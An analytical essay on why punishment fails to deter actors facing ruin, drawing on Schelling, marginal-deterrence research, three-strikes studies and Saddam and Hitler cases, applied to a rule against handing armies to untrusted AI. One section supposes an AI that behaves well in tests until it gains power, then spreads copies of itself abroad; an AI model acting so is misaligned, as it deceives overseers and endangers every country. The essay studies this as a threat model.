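# Why Deterrence Fails Against Actors With Nothing Left to Lose, and What That Means for Rules on Dangerous AI

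## What a deterrent threat is and what it needs

Deterrence means discouraging an act by making whoever might commit it expect to end up worse off. Police forces, tax offices and parents all depend on it. Governments have thought hardest about it in connection with nuclear weapons. Throughout the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union threatened each other with these weapons in the hope of never using them.

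Most deterrence theory dates from the Cold War, when the American and Soviet governments both had a great deal to lose. A threat of punishment is much weaker when its target expects ruin whether or not it complies. A government about to lose a war can be in that position, and it may also have the strongest motive of anyone to do what other states most want to prevent. This is now a practical problem for proposed international rules on dangerous artificial intelligence, because international rules are usually enforced by threatening punishment.

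### Deterrence, compellence and brute force

The vocabulary of deterrence comes mostly from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) described deterrence as convincing a possible enemy that holding back from some act is in his own interest. The enemy can still act, but he holds back because he expects a better outcome that way. Biddle (2020), in *Coercion Theory*, an introduction for military officers, cites the political scientist Karl Mueller's remark that deterrence "happens in the mind of the potential aggressor". She also points out that when a state refrains from attacking, outsiders can't be sure whether the threat worked or the state never intended to attack. Failures of deterrence are therefore much easier to count than successes.

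Schelling coined the word compellence for a threat that aims to make an adversary do something, or stop doing something it has already begun. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, he wrote that compellence differs from deterrence in timing and in who has to move first. A state can deter by laying a minefield and waiting indefinitely, but to compel, it has to start something unpleasant and keep it up until the other side gives way. It also has to set a deadline, since otherwise the other side can keep putting off compliance. Giving way is also more humiliating under compellence, because a state that withdraws its troops under bombardment has visibly submitted, while one that never crosses a minefield can claim that it never wanted to. Biddle reports that Alexander Downes concluded from five empirical studies that compellence succeeds only about 35 percent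 of the time, though she adds that such figures depend on how each researcher codes the cases.

Schelling treated deterrence and compellence as the two forms of coercion, and both need the target's cooperation, however grudging. Brute force doesn't, because the stronger side simply takes, holds or blocks something. In "The Diplomacy of Violence", the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling wrote that a country with enough strength can forcibly repel, seize, disarm, confine and deny access. He observed that forcible action works against weeds and floods as well as armies, while inflicting pain achieves something only if the victim can feel it or "has something to lose".

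Schelling used prison to show that the same instrument can serve either purpose. A state that locks up criminals to keep them off the streets measures success by how many it holds, but if it uses the threat of prison to deter crime, it measures success by how few it has to lock up.

Biddle finds all three in the Gulf crisis of 1990 and 1991. The United States first sent troops to the region to deter Iraq from moving into Saudi Arabia. Then it bombed Iraq, largely to compel the Iraqi army to leave occupied Kuwait. If Iraq still refused, the United States and its allies were ready to invade Kuwait and drive that army out, which would require no decision from Iraq.

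### Punishment, denial, and denial of capability

Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of lecture notes, describes the two standard ways to make a forbidden act look unattractive. Deterrence by punishment threatens an aggressor with unacceptable harm after the attack. Deterrence by denial convinces the aggressor that the attack would not succeed without unacceptable losses. A householder who puts up a sign promising to prosecute burglars is trying to deter them by punishment, and one who fits a conspicuous steel door is trying to deter them by denial.

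The lecture notes credit the distinction to Snyder (1961), in *Deterrence and Defense*, a book that tried to combine those two subjects in a single theory. Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist, had been working on the distinction for some time. The Royal Australian Navy (2025) traces deterrence by denial to a 1960 essay of his, and Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, cites his January 1959 Princeton monograph, which has both terms in its title.

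Yamashita, a Japanese air force colonel, draws on that monograph to describe the trade-off between punishment and denial. Punishment threatens greater damage, but the aggressor has more reason to doubt that it will come, since a state that retaliates with its most destructive weapons invites the same in return. A defending army does less damage, but it is much more likely to fight, and an aggressor can estimate its losses fairly well. *Beyond deterrence* (2023), a paper on denial strategies, adds that a state can display its defences in exercises more easily than it can display a willingness to punish, and that the defences are still useful if the attack comes anyway. Schelling argued that revenge has no such use in the case of the Cold War, because a hundred million Soviet deaths would do nothing to stop a Soviet attack, least of all if the United States inflicted them afterwards.

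Snyder conceded that nobody can draw a sharp line between punishment and denial. An army too weak to win may still fight to inflict losses on the aggressor, and the prospect of those losses can deter the aggressor as a punishment would. The distinction is still worth keeping because the two kinds of threat fail for different reasons.

Denial and punishment both work by persuasion, though this is easy to miss with denial. *Legacies Worth Considering* describes a tradition of thought that treats coercion by either means as a psychological mechanism. A fortified border deters a government only if the government knows about the fortifications and believes they would hold. A government that underrates them will attack. A government that judges them correctly might also attack, if it has decided that a one-in-ten chance of success is better than what it has now.

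Denial of capability, by contrast, makes an act physically impossible by keeping the means out of the actor's hands, whatever the actor believes or wants. A state with no enriched uranium or plutonium cannot build a nuclear bomb, whether its leaders are cautious, reckless or mistaken about the odds. This belongs in Schelling's category of brute force, where he put denying access. Yamashita quotes Snyder making much the same distinction between deterrence, which works on an enemy's intentions, and defence, which reduces the enemy's capability to do harm.

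One way to tell them apart is to imagine keeping the measure secret. Neither a secret plan for revenge nor a secret minefield deters anyone, but the minefield still stops tanks. Many real measures do both. A bank vault discourages thieves who have heard about it and stops those who come anyway with a drill. The second effect does not depend on the thief's state of mind, so it can work even against an actor in despair.

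The shared word "denial" confuses even specialists. The Royal Australian Navy mentions Richard Dunley's complaint that Australia's Defence Strategic Review did not make clear what denial meant or what kind of scenario its writers had in mind.

### What a threat needs

According to Yamashita, the generally accepted conditions for deterrence are that the deterring state has enough military capability, is willing to use it, and gets the other side to recognise both.

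The most obvious requirement is capability. The state making the threat must be able to carry it out even after the forbidden act, which may have weakened that state.

Will is harder to establish, and the literature usually calls it credibility. The target has to believe that the threatener would carry out the threat, even though doing so might badly hurt the threatener. Schelling observed that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt whether they would defend France. Much of his work concerns ways to reduce such doubt. A state can station its own soldiers where an invader would have to kill them, or stake its reputation so publicly that backing down would be worse than fighting. An army can burn the bridge behind it to show the enemy that it cannot retreat. Each method makes the threat more believable by limiting the threatener's own choices.

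The target also has to understand the threat. It needs to know which acts bring punishment and which do not, and to have enough control over itself to respond. Schelling doubted that warnings from British and American diplomats ever got through to Mohammad Mossadegh, Iran's prime minister in the early 1950s, during the quarrel over the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company. He also cautioned that a government does not reach decisions as a person does. A warning may frighten a foreign minister who has no say over the army, and so change nothing.

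Finally, the target must do better by obeying than by disobeying and facing the penalty. Biddle writes that coercion will fail if the target "has already suffered all it can". It will also fail if the target does not believe the threatener's assurance, the often unspoken promise that it will not suffer anyway if it obeys. Schelling wrote in 1960 that an enemy with no tolerable way out may react like a trapped lion.

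### A government that is losing a war

Suppose a government's army is in retreat and its allies have stopped sending help. Its leaders expect occupation within months, followed by their own imprisonment or death. They also have access to an AI system that might be able to turn the war around. It could plan operations faster than any general staff, direct drones along the whole front and break into the enemy's networks. To get the full benefit, they would have to put it in command, because having officers check each order would slow it to their speed. They might also let it run the state, including the factories, the police and the broadcasters.

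The AI system in this case is untrusted, meaning that nobody can establish whether it is loyal to the people using it. It may be perfectly loyal, but it may also have picked up an aim of its own during training, or somebody may have tampered with it. Good behaviour in tests would not settle the matter, because a disloyal system that understood its situation well enough would have reason to behave well until it had power. The worry is about loyalty rather than competence, since an incompetent system would be no use to the losing government. A more capable system would give the leaders a better chance of winning, but it would also make the consequences worse if it were disloyal.

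Control has passed to a machine when no human can countermand it in practice, even if the constitution or the army's regulations still name a human commander. An officer who reads a machine's recommendation and can refuse it still holds command. A rule would have to deal with doubtful cases in between, but the losing government's choice at the extreme is clear enough.

Other states have good reasons to want a rule against that choice. If the system is disloyal, the harm may not stay inside one country's borders. The system would control an army and its factories, no foreign ministry knows how to bargain with it, and it could copy itself to other countries more easily than soldiers could cross into them. The winning side might also feel pressed to put its own AI system in command to keep up, with no better evidence of loyalty. The losing government would get most of the benefit if the gamble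 succeeded, because it would survive, while countries that had no part in the war would share the loss if it failed.

The simplest rule would be a treaty in which states promise never to give an untrusted AI system control of their armed forces or government, and agree to punish any state that does. This is deterrence by punishment, and it would have to work the first time. Schelling noted that "there is no second chance" when the forbidden act cannot be undone. Other states could try to compel the government to take back control, but compellence has a poor record even against governments that can comply, and this one might not be able to.

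After the handover it is also unclear whom the threat would be aimed at. Schelling remarked that a driver can make other drivers give way by threatening a collision, but that this does not work on an unmanned vehicle. An AI system in command may care about some things that other states could threaten, but if nobody can establish its loyalties, nobody can be confident what those things are. The treaty's threat therefore has to deter the leaders before they hand over command. Those leaders are already under attack, and they would weigh any penalty in the treaty against what they expect from the victors.

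## Why a larger penalty does nothing to an actor already facing ruin

Suppose the losing government's leaders value victory at 100 and ruin at 0. Ruin means occupation followed by prison or execution, the worst outcome they can suffer. Every other outcome lies in between, depending on how much they would value it.

If the leaders obey the treaty and keep the AI system out of command, they can expect an outcome worth B, their baseline. If they hand over command, the gamble succeeds with chance q and brings them victory. Otherwise it ends in ruin. The gamble is therefore worth q × 100 plus (1 − q) × 0, or simply 100q, and the leaders obey only if

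B ≥ 100q

Suppose the system has a 10 percent chance of saving the losing state's leaders, which makes the gamble worth 10. A secure state might have a baseline of 70, so it obeys rather than give that up for something worth 10. The losing state might have a baseline of 2, because its leaders still see a slim chance of a ceasefire or a lenient victor. They take the gamble because it is worth five times what they have.

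The break-even chance is the probability of success above which the gamble looks better than obeying. On this scale it equals the baseline as a percentage, so it is 70 percent for the secure state and 2 percent for the losing one, although both face the same treaty and the same machine.

The chance q already includes the leaders' doubts about the system. If they give it a 40 percent chance of being able to turn the war around and a 25 percent chance of being loyal, q is 10 percent. The leaders can think that the system will probably betray them and still have good reason to put it in command. Warnings about disloyal AI would stop them only by pushing q below 2 percent.

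The baseline is harder to estimate because it measures how the leaders feel about their prospects, not how much territory they hold. A baseline of 2 means that they would be barely willing to trade the defeat they expect for a 2 percent chance of victory and a 98 percent chance of ruin. Foreign governments can only infer this number, and leaders who want concessions have a reason to exaggerate their desperation.

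### What a penalty can and cannot change

So far a failed gamble has meant ruin for everyone, but failure alone might not ruin a secure state. Suppose the state would still be worth 60 after a failed gamble, and the chance of success is 30 percent. With no treaty, the gamble is worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 60 = 72, slightly more than the state's baseline of 70, so it gambles. If other states threaten a punishment that would leave it with nothing after a failed gamble, the value of the gamble drops to 30 and the state obeys. Deterrence by punishment works here because the state had 60 points to lose.

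The same promise has almost no effect on the losing state. Without the treaty, a failed gamble might leave its leaders with an outcome worth 1, since they were heading for defeat anyway. At a 10 percent chance of success, the gamble is worth 10.9 without the punishment and 10 with it. The harshest penalty available lowers the gamble's value by only 0.9, when deterrence would require lowering it by almost 9. Doubling the penalty would not lower it further, because the leaders' outcome cannot fall below 0.

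Punishment can still matter if it also reaches a government whose gamble succeeds. Let c be the chance that other states punish the winner so severely that victory becomes ruin too. The gamble now pays off only if it succeeds and the punishment fails to arrive, so the leaders obey only if

B ≥ 100 × q × (1 − c)

With a baseline of 2 and a 10 percent chance of success, c must be at least 80 percent, and the leaders strictly prefer to obey only if it is higher. The required c rises quickly as the gamble improves.

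| Baseline | Break-even chance | Certainty needed at a 10% chance of success | Certainty needed at a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70% | none | none |
| 30 | 30% | none | 40% |
| 10 | 10% | none | 80% |
| 5 | 5% | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 2% | 80% | 96% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Better AI moves a government from the third column towards the fourth. A threat just strong enough to deter a losing state from turning to a weak system would no longer be enough once a good one was available.

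The size of the penalty does matter to a winner, up to the point where it wipes out the value of the victory. Trade sanctions rarely come close to doing that. Even if the leaders were certain that sanctions would come and would destroy half the value of the victory, the gamble would still be worth 5, against a baseline of 2. To deter this government, the chance of punishment multiplied by the share of the victory's value that the punishment destroys has to reach 80 percent.

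That standard would be hard to meet even for a great power dealing with a small one, and victory makes it harder. The enemy the government has just beaten may be one of the states that promised to punish it. The others would have to attack a country whose AI system has just won a war against the odds. Their chance of success might be decent when averaged over everything that could happen after a handover, but the leaders care only about the cases in which the gamble works, when their country is strongest.

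Leaders who expect to die if they obey have a baseline of 0, so any chance of success, even one in a thousand, makes a system worth trying. Even if they were sure to be punished for winning, they would only be indifferent between trying and obeying. To deter them, other states would have to give them something better to expect from obeying or lower the chance that the gamble succeeds.

### Disbelief, irrationality and a taste for risk

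The leaders in this example are rational. They choose the better of two outcomes and would obey if they were secure. People often blame a failure of deterrence on a mad leader, but calmer people in the same position would make the same choice. A state that relies on its opponent being rational therefore has no protection here.

Disbelief in the threat is a separate problem. Even if Schelling's methods for making threats believable removed all doubt that other states would punish a failed gamble, the losing government would still gamble, because it expects failure to ruin it even without the punishment. Credibility helps only with the threat to punish a winner, where it raises c.

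Prospect theory gives a third explanation, which is easy to confuse with the arithmetic because both predict that people who are losing will gamble. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published the theory in 1979. They argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and tend to take risks to avoid a loss that they would not take to secure a gain. In one of their experiments, most people preferred an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble's average loss is 3,200.

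The losing government's choice doesn't depend on a taste for risk, since a leader without one still prefers 10 to 2. Prospect theory matters for governments that are in trouble but not ruined. Suppose a government has a baseline of 20 and a 15 percent chance of success. By the arithmetic, it should obey. But if its leaders still judge outcomes against their prewar borders, they may see 20 as a painful loss and gamble to win everything back. If Kahneman and Tversky were right about leaders as well as experimental subjects, the arithmetic understates how many governments a threat would fail to deter.

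The explanations call for different responses. A state can commit more firmly to a threat its opponent doubts, and it might make an opponent less risk-seeking by giving it time to get used to its losses. Neither response helps much with leaders who have judged their position correctly.

### Whose ruin it is

A country and its leaders can have very different baselines. Most people survive a lost war and an occupation, but the president who started the war may die, or may lose office and go to prison.

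Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, treated this as a principal-agent problem: the difficulty of getting someone to act on your behalf when they know more than you do and want something different. A head of state usually knows far more than the voters about how a foreign intervention is going. A leader gambles for resurrection when he prolongs a failing war because ending it would ruin him, while a late change of fortune might save him.

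Suppose peace now is worth 40 to a country at war. If the war goes on, there is a 10 percent chance of victory, worth 100, and a 90 percent chance of a worse defeat, worth 10. Fighting on is worth 10 + 9 = 19, so the country should make peace. But its leader expects voters to remove him after any defeat, early or late, so peace is worth 0 to him and fighting on is worth 10. He keeps fighting, and threatening to remove him doesn't change his choice because he already expects it. Economists describe the managers of insolvent banks in the same way, since once a bank has lost its shareholders' money, its managers can make wild loans with depositors' money.

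This complicates any rule against handing command to untrusted AI. The treaty would bind a state, which may have plenty to lose, but the leaders who make the decision may not. Threatening the country with further hardship deters them only to the extent that they care about the country.

Some leaders do care what happens to their people after a defeat, and this is the main reason a losing government might obey the rules after all. Their people would survive a defeat but might not survive a disloyal AI system with an army. For leaders who would rather be executed than risk that, defeat is not the worst outcome. On a scale where the destruction of their people is 0 and success is 100, defeat might be worth 40. By the same arithmetic that applies to anyone else, they would then gamble only if their chance of success were above 40 percent.

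*Iraq*, published in National Strategy Forum Review in the spring of 2002, appeared while the Bush administration was considering how to remove Saddam Hussein from power. It argued that once his removal was the declared aim, he would have "nothing to lose" by using chemical or biological weapons, and that an American threat to strike back would be irrelevant.

### How the same problem appears in law

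Courts have dealt with people whom penalties can't deter for much longer than treaty negotiators have, and some of the results are measurable. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if he has too little money to pay what a court might order. The economist Steven Shavell analysed the consequences in a 1986 article.

Suppose a contractor who stores chemicals owns $10,000 in total. Each year there is a 1 percent chance that a leak will do $1 million of damage to the town, so the average yearly harm is $10,000. He could remove the risk by spending $2,000, and the town would be much better off if he did. But the most a court can take from him is $10,000, so on average the leak costs him only $100 a year, and he doesn't spend the money. Raising his liability to $10 million makes no difference, because a $1 million judgment would already take everything he owns.

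Lawmakers use remedies that all work before the accident. They can make the actor buy insurance, require him to own enough to cover the damage, or send an inspector to check the tanks.

Criminal law has a closely related problem, which the economist George Stigler called marginal deterrence. Penalties have to discourage crime, but they also have to give people who commit a crime anyway a reason not to do something worse. If robbery carries the same sentence as murder, a robber has no legal reason to leave a witness alive.

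Iyengar's 2008 working paper, *I'd Rather Be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb*, contrasts Stigler's argument with Gary Becker's. In Becker's classic model, the efficient system gives every crime the maximum penalty and catches few offenders, because harsh sentences cost less than a large police force. Stigler replied that such a system deters people only from committing a first crime, since an offender who has already incurred the maximum penalty faces no added punishment for further crimes.

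A president who already expects a life sentence for war crimes has nothing more to fear from a treaty that threatens a second life sentence for giving an AI control of his army.

### The three-strikes laws

American states ran something close to a test of marginal deterrence in the 1990s. Between 1993 and 1995, 24 of them passed "three strikes" laws, which typically gave a life sentence, with no release for at least 25 years, to anyone convicted of a third serious violent crime. California's law was the harshest. An offender with two prior serious or violent felonies could get 25 years to life for any further felony, even a minor one.

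Marvell and Moody (2001), in *The Lethal Effects of Three-Strikes Laws*, suspected that such laws would increase homicides. A robber with two strikes faces a sentence close to the one for murder, so he might kill people who could identify him. Marvell and Moody reckoned that even rare killings of this kind could have a large effect. There are about six murders for every thousand other violent crimes, so one extra killing per thousand would raise homicides by about 17 percent.

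They compared all 50 states from 1970 to 1998, controlling for age structure, the economy, prison population, and lasting differences between states. The laws were associated with 10 to 12 percent more homicides in the short run and 23 to 29 percent more in the long run, or about 3,300 extra deaths a year across the 24 states. Other crimes barely changed, which makes it less likely that homicides rose because of a general increase in crime in those states. *Unintended Consequences of Politically Popular Sentencing Policy* (Kovandzic, Sloan and Vieraitis, 2002) repeated the analysis with cities and, according to UPI (2002), found 13 to 14 percent more homicides in the short term and 16 to 24 percent more in the long term.

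There are good reasons to doubt that the laws caused all of this. Marvell and Moody pointed out that the harshest laws had the smallest effect. California's homicide rate was about 3 percent higher in one version of their analysis and 3 percent lower in another, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero. If fear of a third strike drove people to kill witnesses, California should have had the largest increase in killings. Most of the other states hardly used their laws. By the middle of 1998, California had sentenced 4,468 people under its law, while Georgia and Florida had each sentenced about 8 per million inhabitants. For the theory to hold in those states, criminals must have feared a law that prosecutors rarely applied.

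Marvell and Moody also acknowledged Shavell's objection that killing a witness removes some evidence but brings far more police. In 1997 American police solved about 66 percent of murders and 26 percent of reported robberies, so a robber who kills usually raises his risk of capture even if the sentence is the same. The city study cannot settle these doubts, because it covers the same laws in the same years.

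Iyengar instead followed individual offenders, using the records of people arrested in Los Angeles, San Francisco and San Diego between 1990 and 1999. She compared people who had committed the same crimes in a different order, because on her reading of the law the order decided how many strikes they had. A burglary starts the count and any later felony adds to it, so a man who committed a burglary and then a theft has two strikes, while a man who committed the theft first has one. Because they face different sentences, she reasoned that any difference that emerged between such men after the law took effect in 1994 would be due to the law.

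Iyengar's main results fit Stigler's theory well. Crime fell by 20 percent among offenders facing a second strike and by 28 percent among those facing a third. But when third-strike offenders committed a new crime, it was about 9 percentage points more likely to be violent. Robbery replaced burglary, which brings in similar goods without force. Some offenders moved to other states. Iyengar acknowledged that part of the shift toward violence might have occurred because the law mainly discouraged non-violent offenders, which would make those who remained more violent on average even if nobody had switched to violent crime.

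Open Philanthropy's *The impacts of incarceration on crime*, a review that reanalysed several of the studies, later raised a more serious problem. It concluded that Iyengar had apparently misread the statute. Only serious or violent felonies count as strikes, whatever their order, so a theft never adds one. Both men in her example have one strike and face the same sentence, so comparing them can't measure the effect of an extra strike.

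The two studies also disagree about murder. Marvell and Moody found that it increased, while Iyengar found that it became less common among the crimes third-strike offenders committed. She attributed this to the death penalty, which offenders could still face for premeditated murder and which was worse than a third-strike sentence.

Parker, in *Why California's 'Three Strikes' Fails as Crime and Economic Policy*, modelled five decades of Californian data and found no effect of the law on violent crime in either direction. Some evidence suggests that flat penalties make crime more violent, but it is much weaker than the theory. The large estimate comes from states that barely used their laws, and the study of the state that used its law most appears to rest on a mistake.

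### Severity and certainty in practice

Other research does support a different part of the arithmetic, that severity matters less when punishment is unlikely. In another study of California's law, Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared people who had two strikes with people charged with two strikeable crimes but convicted of a lesser offence for one of them. Those with two strikes faced about four times as long in prison for a further felony, and police rearrested them about 15 percent less often. When Open Philanthropy reran the data, almost all of that reduction was in drug crimes. Murder arrests were much higher among those with two strikes, as Stigler might have predicted, but the reviewer put little weight on this because murders are so rare.

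Drink-driving laws show the same pattern. Finland raised its maximum sentence from two years to four in 1950, and to eight for fatal accidents in 1957, without any obvious drop in accidents. H. Laurence Ross, whose 1982 book on the subject the review summarises, suggested that harsher sentences matter little to drivers who don't expect to be caught. He added that judges and police tend to avoid imposing penalties they think extreme.

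Certain punishment has done better, though not everywhere. In New Jersey, researchers sent threats of jail to people on probation whom they judged able to pay their overdue fines and other payments. In the group that received only the threat, 39 percent eventually paid in full, compared with 13 percent of those who received no threat. Hawaii's HOPE programme gave probationers random drug tests and a short, immediate jail stay for each failure. After a year, 21 percent of those assigned to it had been arrested for a new crime, compared with 47 percent of the others. When four counties on the mainland copied the programme, the figures were 40 and 44 percent.

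All of these people still had their freedom to lose. They could do what the authorities asked, and the authorities could check on them every week.

### What does not carry over to states

Courts and states differ most in how a worse act affects the chance of punishment. Shavell objects to the three-strikes argument on the grounds that the worse act makes punishment more likely. A robber who kills a witness, for example, makes the police look harder for him. But a losing government that wins its war by handing command to a machine weakens those who would punish it and may occupy some of them, so the worse act makes punishment less likely.

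Domestic legal systems also have more control over what an offender faces if he stops at the lesser crime. If robbery is punished as severely as murder, a legislature can shorten the sentence for robbery. The states behind an AI treaty can penalize a government for breaking it, but when that government faces ruin at the hands of an enemy, they don't control what happens to it if it complies. They would have to persuade the enemy to offer better terms.

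A rule against giving untrusted AI control of an army can also tolerate less failure than three-strikes laws can. Marvell and Moody's short-run estimate implies that those laws turned about 6 in every 10,000 violent crimes into killings. Legislators can weigh those deaths against the laws' benefits and change the laws after a few years of data. The AI rule covers far fewer decisions, and one failure could affect every other country.

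The arithmetic is more useful for states than for criminals because a government has lawyers, intelligence services and time to consider its position. Marvell and Moody had to assume that some robbers wrongly expected prosecutors to apply rarely used laws, and drivers in Ross's studies misjudged their chances of being stopped. A government may also get the odds wrong, as governments often do in war, but it is more likely than a frightened robber to have done the calculation at all.

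A government also needs many people to carry out its decisions, and they may not be facing ruin themselves. National Strategy Forum Review asked whether any Iraqi commander would obey an order to fire chemical weapons, knowing what would happen to him personally. A general who expects to survive the war and go home has much more to lose than his president, so a threat may deter him when it would not deter the president. This matters less when an order needs fewer such people. Launching missiles takes commanders and crews, but handing control to an AI system that already runs the logistics and the drones might take only a few officials, and the president could choose ones with as little to lose as he has.

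## What leaders facing defeat did when threatened with punishment

If the arithmetic is right, a threat of punishment should restrain a leader who expects to survive the war and have almost no effect on one who doesn't. Past wars offer a rough check. We can look at leaders who had a forbidden weapon, expected ruin if they didn't use it, and were threatened with punishment if they did, and see whether they used it.

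Most of the cases involve chemical weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans their use in war, but many governments kept stocks of them, and some of those governments later lost wars.

A leader who expects the worst possible outcome anyway will still gamble only if the gamble offers him something, such as a chance of rescue or, if he values it, revenge. The arithmetic therefore does not imply that doomed leaders always cause as much harm as they can.

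### Iraq in 1991

Saddam Hussein seized Kuwait in August 1990, and a coalition of 34 governments led by the United States assembled an army to drive him out. He had tens of thousands of chemical weapons and had used them heavily against Iran in the 1980s. In a letter dated 5 January 1991, President George H. W. Bush warned him that Iraq would pay "a terrible price" if it used chemical or biological weapons, destroyed Kuwait's oil fields, or sponsored terrorist attacks on coalition members. *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on President Bush's Letter* (Fitzwater, 1991) made the text public a week later. In Geneva, Secretary of State James Baker told Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, the United States would set out to remove the regime.

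Saddam's troops set fire to the Kuwaiti oil wells as they retreated, and Iraq attempted a terrorist campaign, which failed. But Saddam did not use his chemical weapons, even though the coalition routed his army in 100 hours of ground fighting. The United States stopped the war and left him in power despite the oil fires.

So Bush's warning covered three acts and prevented at most one of them. Schneider (2009), in *Deterrence and Saddam Hussein*, a study for the US Air Force, still gives the threat part of the credit. Schneider thinks Saddam probably feared nuclear retaliation and also knew that American troops were better trained and equipped than his own to fight in gas. The nuclear part of the threat was a bluff. Bush had decided in December that American forces would not respond to a chemical attack with chemical or nuclear weapons, and Baker later wrote that he had deliberately given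 the opposite impression.

Baker's threats may explain why Saddam burned the wells but held back the gas, since Baker reserved his harshest words for chemical and biological weapons. But it isn't clear that Saddam heard those words. Aziz refused to deliver Bush's letter, and the two men, who both had a stake in the story, gave different accounts. Saddam later told interrogators that he hadn't known Baker's threats had anything to do with chemical weapons. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Aziz said that Iraq held back because of warnings of retaliation.

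Even if the message arrived, it may not have changed much. Buch and Sagan (2013), in *Why Saddam never used chemical arms*, point out that Baker had already threatened to remove the regime if Iraq stayed in Kuwait, and Iraq stayed. This is Stigler's problem of marginal deterrence. If a ruler already faces removal for keeping Kuwait, the same threat gives him no further reason to withhold his chemical weapons. The Washington Institute's *Captured Documents* (2010) summarises a talk by David Palkki, who worked with the regime's captured files. According to Palkki, Saddam believed that the Americans had wanted to topple him since the late 1970s and that they might use nuclear weapons against him whether or not he used gas. Saddam's government had also rehearsed evacuating parts of Baghdad.

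Buch and Sagan find a better explanation in recordings of Saddam's meetings. In mid-January he told his air force commander and his son-in-law to have chemical and biological warheads ready to strike Saudi and Israeli cities, but only if "we are obliged". He also arranged for someone else to give the order if he could not. He was saving the weapons to deter a nuclear attack and to stop the coalition from marching on Baghdad. After his capture he said that Iraq had not used them because its sovereignty was never under threat. He also told interrogators, in remarks quoted in Salon's *Do you think we are mad?* (2004), that using them would have discredited the people who had supported Iraq.

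The recordings deserve more weight than anything Saddam or Aziz said later, because Saddam made these plans before he knew how the war would end, though he may have been performing for his advisers. He expected to survive. He thought the Americans would give up once 5,000 of their soldiers had died, but Iraq killed 148 in battle. When his army collapsed, the coalition didn't go on to Baghdad.

Saddam therefore still had a lot to lose, so it is not surprising that he held back his worst weapons. But he had a lot to lose because the coalition's aims were limited, and it is hard to find any further effect from the threat of punishment. Saddam told his advisers that the weapons had kept the Americans out of Baghdad. He may have been partly right, since Schneider includes fear of a chemical or biological war among eight reasons why Bush stopped.

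### Iraq in 2003

Twelve years later Bush's son, George W. Bush, prepared to invade Iraq and overthrow Saddam, which his father had avoided. In "Suicide From Fear of Death?", published in Foreign Affairs at the start of 2003, the political scientist Richard Betts argued that Saddam had held back in 1991 because nobody had cornered him. If an invasion looked likely to overthrow him, Betts wrote, he would have no reason left not to use biological weapons against American cities.

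Supporters of the war argued that Saddam was so reckless that he might one day attack the United States whatever the consequences. Betts replied that a leader willing to destroy himself in an unprovoked attack would certainly lash out when someone came to destroy him, but that if Saddam was more careful than that, the United States could go on deterring him.

The American intelligence agencies had said something similar in a letter to the Senate from the CIA (2002). The letter said that Saddam seemed, for the time being, to be stopping short of terrorist attacks on the United States. If he decided that he could no longer deter an invasion, he would probably become much less constrained, and he might help Islamist terrorists attack Americans as his "last chance to exact vengeance". The letter also included an exchange from a closed hearing, in which Senator Carl Levin asked a senior intelligence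 officer how likely Saddam was to start an attack with such weapons if he did not feel threatened. The officer thought the likelihood was low. Levin then asked how likely Saddam was to use them if the United States attacked and he thought he was in extremis. "Pretty high, in my view," said the officer. The officer's two estimates differed because Saddam's baseline was different in the second case, although his weapons and the American power to retaliate were the same.

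The invasion never tested this prediction, because Iraq had no militarily significant quantities of such weapons on the eve of the war. *Understanding Saddam*, an essay in The National Interest by the military analyst Michael Eisenstadt, reports this. Saddam had wanted his neighbours to believe he had them, according to *What Was Saddam Thinking?* (Opinio Juris, 2006), which discusses a Pentagon study of the regime. He gave up the pretence only in the last months before the war, and by then nobody believed him.

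Saddam also seems not to have expected ruin. According to Eisenstadt, he expected a short, punitive bombing campaign, perhaps with a seizure of the southern oil fields. If the Americans did invade, he believed his army would stop them far from Baghdad while France or Russia arranged a ceasefire. The Pentagon study quoted in Sieff's *Saddam Only Ever Dreamt About WMDs* (2006) found that at the end of March, with American troops well inside Iraq, he apparently still thought the war was going as he had expected. Betts may have been right about what a cornered Saddam would do, but Saddam did not have the weapons and did not know he was cornered until very late.

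Saddam Hussein burned Kuwait's oil wells in 1991, when he was about to lose them. In 2003 he left Iraq's wells largely alone because, according to Eisenstadt, he expected to stay in power and would need the money. The United States had warned against burning wells both times, so the warnings can't explain the difference, but what he expected to keep can. Two wars are limited evidence, though, and in 2003 the invading troops also moved quickly to secure the fields.

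Eisenstadt also concludes that the army needed to overthrow a regime may be much smaller than the one needed to convince its leader that he is in danger. A leader who has not noticed that he is doomed still thinks he has something to lose, so a threat can keep working long after an outside observer would expect it to fail. Governments enforcing a rule on AI might gain some time this way. That time would run out when the leader understood his position, which is also when he would be most tempted to use an untrusted system.

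### Germany in 1945

In 1945 the Allies destroyed a regime that possessed weapons of mass destruction, although Betts wrote that no government had ever done so. Germany had made about 12,000 tons of tabun, a nerve agent that can kill within minutes, and the Allies did not know it existed.

In May 1942 Winston Churchill clearly threatened Adolf Hitler that Britain would use gas against German cities if Germany used it on the Russians, and in June 1943 Franklin Roosevelt promised retaliation in kind. By the usual account, Hitler asked about using nerve agents in the spring of 1943, and Otto Ambros, a chemist and director at the company that made them, told him that the Allies could probably make them too. Ambros was wrong, but Hitler let the matter drop. He still ruled most of Europe and had cities to protect, so this is a fair example of a threat restraining someone with a great deal to lose.

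By the spring of 1945 Hitler had nothing to lose. The Allies were demanding unconditional surrender, and he meant to kill himself rather than be captured. Some of his closest followers, including the propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels and the labour chief Robert Ley, pressed him to use Germany's nerve agents. He never gave the order, and no explanation is generally accepted. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, testified at Nuremberg that sensible officers considered gas warfare insane while Allied bombers could reach Germany's unprotected cities. Speer also claimed to have cut off the supply of raw materials. By then the air force had few aircraft and little fuel for delivering gas.

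Hitler's decision not to use gas in battle counts against the simple view that a doomed leader uses everything he has. The theory can still be made to fit, because gas had almost no chance of saving him and he may have seen no point in using it. But if the theory would fit whether or not he used gas, his decision is little evidence for it.

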